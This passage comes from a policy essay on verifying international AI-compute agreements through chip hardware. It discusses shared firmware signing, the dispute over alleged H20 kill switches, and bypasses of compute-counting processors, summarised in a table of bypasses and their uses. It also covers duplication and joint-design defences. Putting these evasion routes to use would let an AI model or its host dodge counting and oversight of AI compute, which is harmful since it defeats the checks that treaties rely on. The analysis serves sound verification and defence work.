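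Someone other than the weakness's author may also have used it. In 2015 Juniper Networks found unauthorised changes in its firewall software, and outside researchers discovered that an intruder had replaced one of the generator's constants. States can protect themselves by mixing in their own random numbers, as inspectors could with Caliptra's owner slots.

A guarantee processor can count only the computations it has evidence of, so even jointly signed firmware will report an incomplete count if some data bypass the processor. Petrie and Aarne would therefore place the processor directly in the path of the data entering and leaving the AI chip, so that nobody has to trust what the chip does internally. They also consider a separate device that reads the chip's memory, but warn that a skilled attacker might feed it false data through the components in between.

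A processor added after manufacture may be easier to disconnect than one built into the AI chip, so reviewers would have to trace every connection on the circuit board and enclose the whole assembly. They would also have to examine the board's other components. These come from several manufacturers, and many run their own firmware, which a quorum over the main chip's firmware does not control.

### China's questions about the H20

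China publicly raised the possibility of hidden controls on 31 July 2025, when its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA over the H20 chip. NVIDIA had designed the H20 to stay within American export limits. The US government had blocked sales of it in April and lifted the block about two weeks before the summons.

China's cyberspace regulator cited unnamed American experts for its claim that NVIDIA had mature technology to track, locate and remotely disable its chips (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*). It also pointed to calls in Congress for tracking in exported chips. The regulator asked NVIDIA for an explanation and supporting evidence, according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025). It did not publish a test of an H20.

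NVIDIA answered that its chips had no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them." In August it published a longer statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which cites Clipper as a lesson, calls hidden controls a gift to hackers, and compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. Its objection to any single point of control applies equally to a firmware signing key held by one company.

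NVIDIA denied that its chips contain a hidden control, while the regulator said the company knew how to build one. Both claims could be true. Petrie and Aarne think it may be possible to write firmware for existing AI chips that stops them unless the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renews permission. If so, NVIDIA could sell a chip without a kill switch and add one later by update. Joint signing would take away that power, which would answer much of China's complaint. It would not settle whether the chip already contains a hidden circuit, which a vendor can deny far more easily than disprove.

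American policy papers had given the regulator some grounds for concern. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found that chips from NVIDIA and other leading firms already had many of the features needed to restrict their use. It noted that some firms offer licences under which they can switch off certain features remotely.

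The paper also recommended checking a chip's location by timing its reply to a message from a server. A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip at most 1,500 kilometres away, since no signal travels faster than light. Unlike with a hidden tracker, the owner can stop the check by disconnecting the chip, although the server would detect the missing reply.

China's policy afterwards was mixed. By 12 August 2025 Beijing had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government and national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). In January 2026 it let three of its largest technology companies buy the more powerful H200, according to a Reuters report cited by the Washington Examiner.

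Faisal reports that NVIDIA had stopped selling licensed H200s by December, though less advanced chips still brought it $2.4 billion from China in the latest quarter. ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia Faces China AI Crisis as $3 Billion Pipeline Draws US Scrutiny* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 150 Chinese documents and found $3.2 billion of projects tied to restricted NVIDIA processors. This demand is weak evidence about whether the backdoor claim is true, because a university short of computing power may accept a risk that a ministry would not.

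The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, written in support of the US bill, says the bill explicitly forbids kill switches. The passage it quotes says only that nobody may read the bill as requiring one, which would leave a company free to add one.

Bill Foster, the bill's co-sponsor, plans a stricter one for 2027, according to *芯片装追踪说关就关！美议员逼宫英伟达* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 快科技. The new bill would require advanced GPUs to pass a licence check before running, and GPUs that lacked a licence or were in an embargoed region could be shut down remotely. If Congress passed it, future American chips would have the same control that China's regulator alleged the H20 had.

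The tracking software that NVIDIA will require foreign cloud companies to use is milder. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) describes it as a free tool called Fleet Intelligence. *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (快科技, 2026) reports that it covers more than 100,000 GPUs and cautions that it is neither a locator built into the chip nor a remote off switch. As of early December 2026, there was no public evidence of a hidden control in the H20, but no examination trusted by both governments had ruled one out.

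### What splitting the keys still prevents

A supporter of shared custody could reply that a bypass is much harder to use than a signing key. A vendor that holds the whole key can write a new function this week and send it to a single customer. Once several states share the key, any function that the quorum would reject has to be in the design already.

Petrie and Aarne cite reports that NVIDIA needs about three years to design and release a major architectural change, so someone planting a bypass would have to guess well in advance what a treaty would require. Although a court could order Apple to sign special software for an existing phone, it could not add a circuit to chips a customer has already installed. Exposure would also be damaging, because every chip of that model would contain the evidence, including those sold to allies.

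This is a good reply when the bypass does one narrow job, because a circuit that hides one type of computation is useless if the treaty turns out to count another. But a hidden way to load unsigned firmware lets someone add any function later without the quorum's approval, so its designer does not need to predict what the treaty will count.

Accidental flaws require no planning either. Whoever first found the defect in AMD's check could use it for as long as nobody reported it. The vendor has an advantage in finding such flaws because it has the complete design and receives its customers' bug reports, and its government may be able to demand both. A quorum can approve a repair only after someone tells it about the flaw.

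Each new model also gives the vendor another opportunity. Joint control over the firmware of this year's chips does not let the states see next year's design, so a treaty would have to bar new models until the states had reviewed them.

### Bypasses for the host and for a distant rival

Some bypasses need physical access, which hinders some attackers but not the state hosting the chips. That state owns the building and can open a machine whenever it likes, as researchers did when they extracted device keys from working servers. CNAS warns that commercial chip mechanisms are not usually designed to resist a well-resourced attacker with this kind of access. Aarne and Petrie point out that the host would have to compromise many chips to evade limits on AI development, but might need only one to get a powerful model out of the monitored system.

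Even if a distant rival knows of a bypass in every chip, it still needs a way to reach the chips. The host can keep them off the internet, filter what goes in and out, and refuse entry to the vendor's engineers. Aarne and Petrie think keeping the designing bloc away from the chips could remove many concerns about backdoors. However, chips under a treaty may have to accept signed updates and send attestations, either of which could carry a hidden message. A hidden timer could also stop the chips on a chosen date without any message.

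| Bypass | Use to the state hosting the chips | Use to a distant rival |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up code that accepts unsigned firmware | It can run firmware that reports too few computations | Little, unless it can get a file onto the chip |
| Debugging mode that opens without permission | It can alter the chip's records or read its secrets | Little, without a person in the building |
| Predictable device keys | It can sign false reports, if it knows how to predict the keys | It can imitate the host's chips, for example to fake a violation |
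| Data path that avoids the guarantee processor | It can compute without being counted | It may be able to copy data, if the path leads to a network |
| Hidden shutdown command | None | It can stop the chips, if the command reaches them |

China would have reason to worry that NVIDIA had built a bypass for the American government, which might use it to conceal a forbidden training run in Texas or shut down a data centre in Shanghai. China could protect the Shanghai chips fairly well by isolating them and refusing to sign suspicious updates. Neither measure would help it check the chips in Texas, where the United States would control the building, so it would have to rely on the design being sound.

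### Reviewing, designing or duplicating the hardware

Aarne and Petrie suggest three ways for rival states to gain trust in a design, and expect the states to use different ways for different components. The quickest is to review an existing design. An international body would probably start with an interim standard based on current technology. Aarne and Petrie describe such a standard as better than nothing.

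Commercial designs would make a poor permanent standard. Vendors rush their chips to market with too little security testing, and buyers can rarely judge how secure the chips are. The security functions may also be so closely tied to the rest of a company's chip that other manufacturers could not copy them separately.

Open projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra avoid some of these problems. So does seL4, the core of an operating system, whose developers have proved mathematically that its code meets its specification. That proof holds only if the hardware works correctly, so the states would still have to examine the processor running it.

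An H100 has about 80 billion transistors, too many for any team to follow the purpose of each one. Reviewing the small open-source guarantee processor is much more realistic, provided it controls the data path.

Reviewers may miss a weakness that a designer has hidden well. Aarne and Petrie therefore propose that experts from each side demand a reason for every design choice and treat any choice that nobody can justify as suspect. If the states still didn't trust an existing design, they could create a new one together, settling on choices that no major participant objected to.

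A difficulty with this approach is that a government's experts might have a sound reason for a design choice but be forbidden to tell their rivals what it is. Something similar happened with DES, an American encryption standard that IBM developed with the NSA's help in the 1970s. Outsiders long suspected that its unexplained tables of numbers hid a backdoor. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, revealed that the team had chosen the tables to resist an attack that was not publicly known at the time of the design, and had kept quiet to avoid giving the attack away.

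Joint design seems most worthwhile for the tamper-resistant enclosure. Engineers can prove some properties of firmware and chip logic mathematically, but Aarne and Petrie note that physical defences are much harder to verify this way. A new enclosure could also draw on what each state knows about breaking into equipment, if the states were willing to share it.

Duplication requires less cooperation. Two blocs each design and make a guarantee processor to the same specification, and everything passes through both. Suppose the limit on a training run is 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If bloc A's processor counts 0.9 × 10<sup>26</sup> and bloc B's counts 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup>, the outputs do not match and the device locks. A bypass in only one processor would not let a host hide a violation. Aarne and Petrie add that countries outside the two blocs could also trust the device if they believed the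 blocs would not collude.

The overhead of duplicating the processor looks bearable, rising from 5% to 10% in Aarne and Petrie's example. The processors are also simple enough to make on older production lines, which both the United States and China have. But the part that compares the two outputs has no duplicate, so both blocs must trust it and the enclosure around it. Aarne and Petrie suggest using several nested enclosures from different blocs. Duplication also cannot catch a mistake in the shared specification, because both processors would repeat it.

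A more serious problem is that either bloc could lock its rival's chips by deliberately making its own processor disagree. Duplication therefore protects well against a host that wants to cheat, but gives a distant rival a new means of sabotage. It fits an agreement based on reports better than one that chips enforce. Each processor could sign its own report, and the verifier could compare the two elsewhere. A mismatch would then lead to an inspection while the chips kept running.

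Aarne and Petrie also describe an arrangement in which each bloc builds the enclosures for the other bloc's chips. Bloc A would want the enclosures it builds to keep bloc B out, and bloc B could keep bloc A away from the chips once they were installed. They reject the same exchange for guarantee processors. If bloc A designed the processors in bloc B's data centres, it might hide a flaw in the licensing function and use it to restrict bloc B's chips.

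Whichever approach the states chose, they would still need to ensure that the factory made the design they had approved. Aarne and Petrie suggest having inspectors test finished devices and locking the manufacturing equipment so that it can produce another design only with an international representative's authorisation. They also suggest distributing devices to customers at random, so that someone who had tampered with one batch could not arrange to buy it. Random distribution would not protect against a bypass in the approved design, because every customer would receive it.
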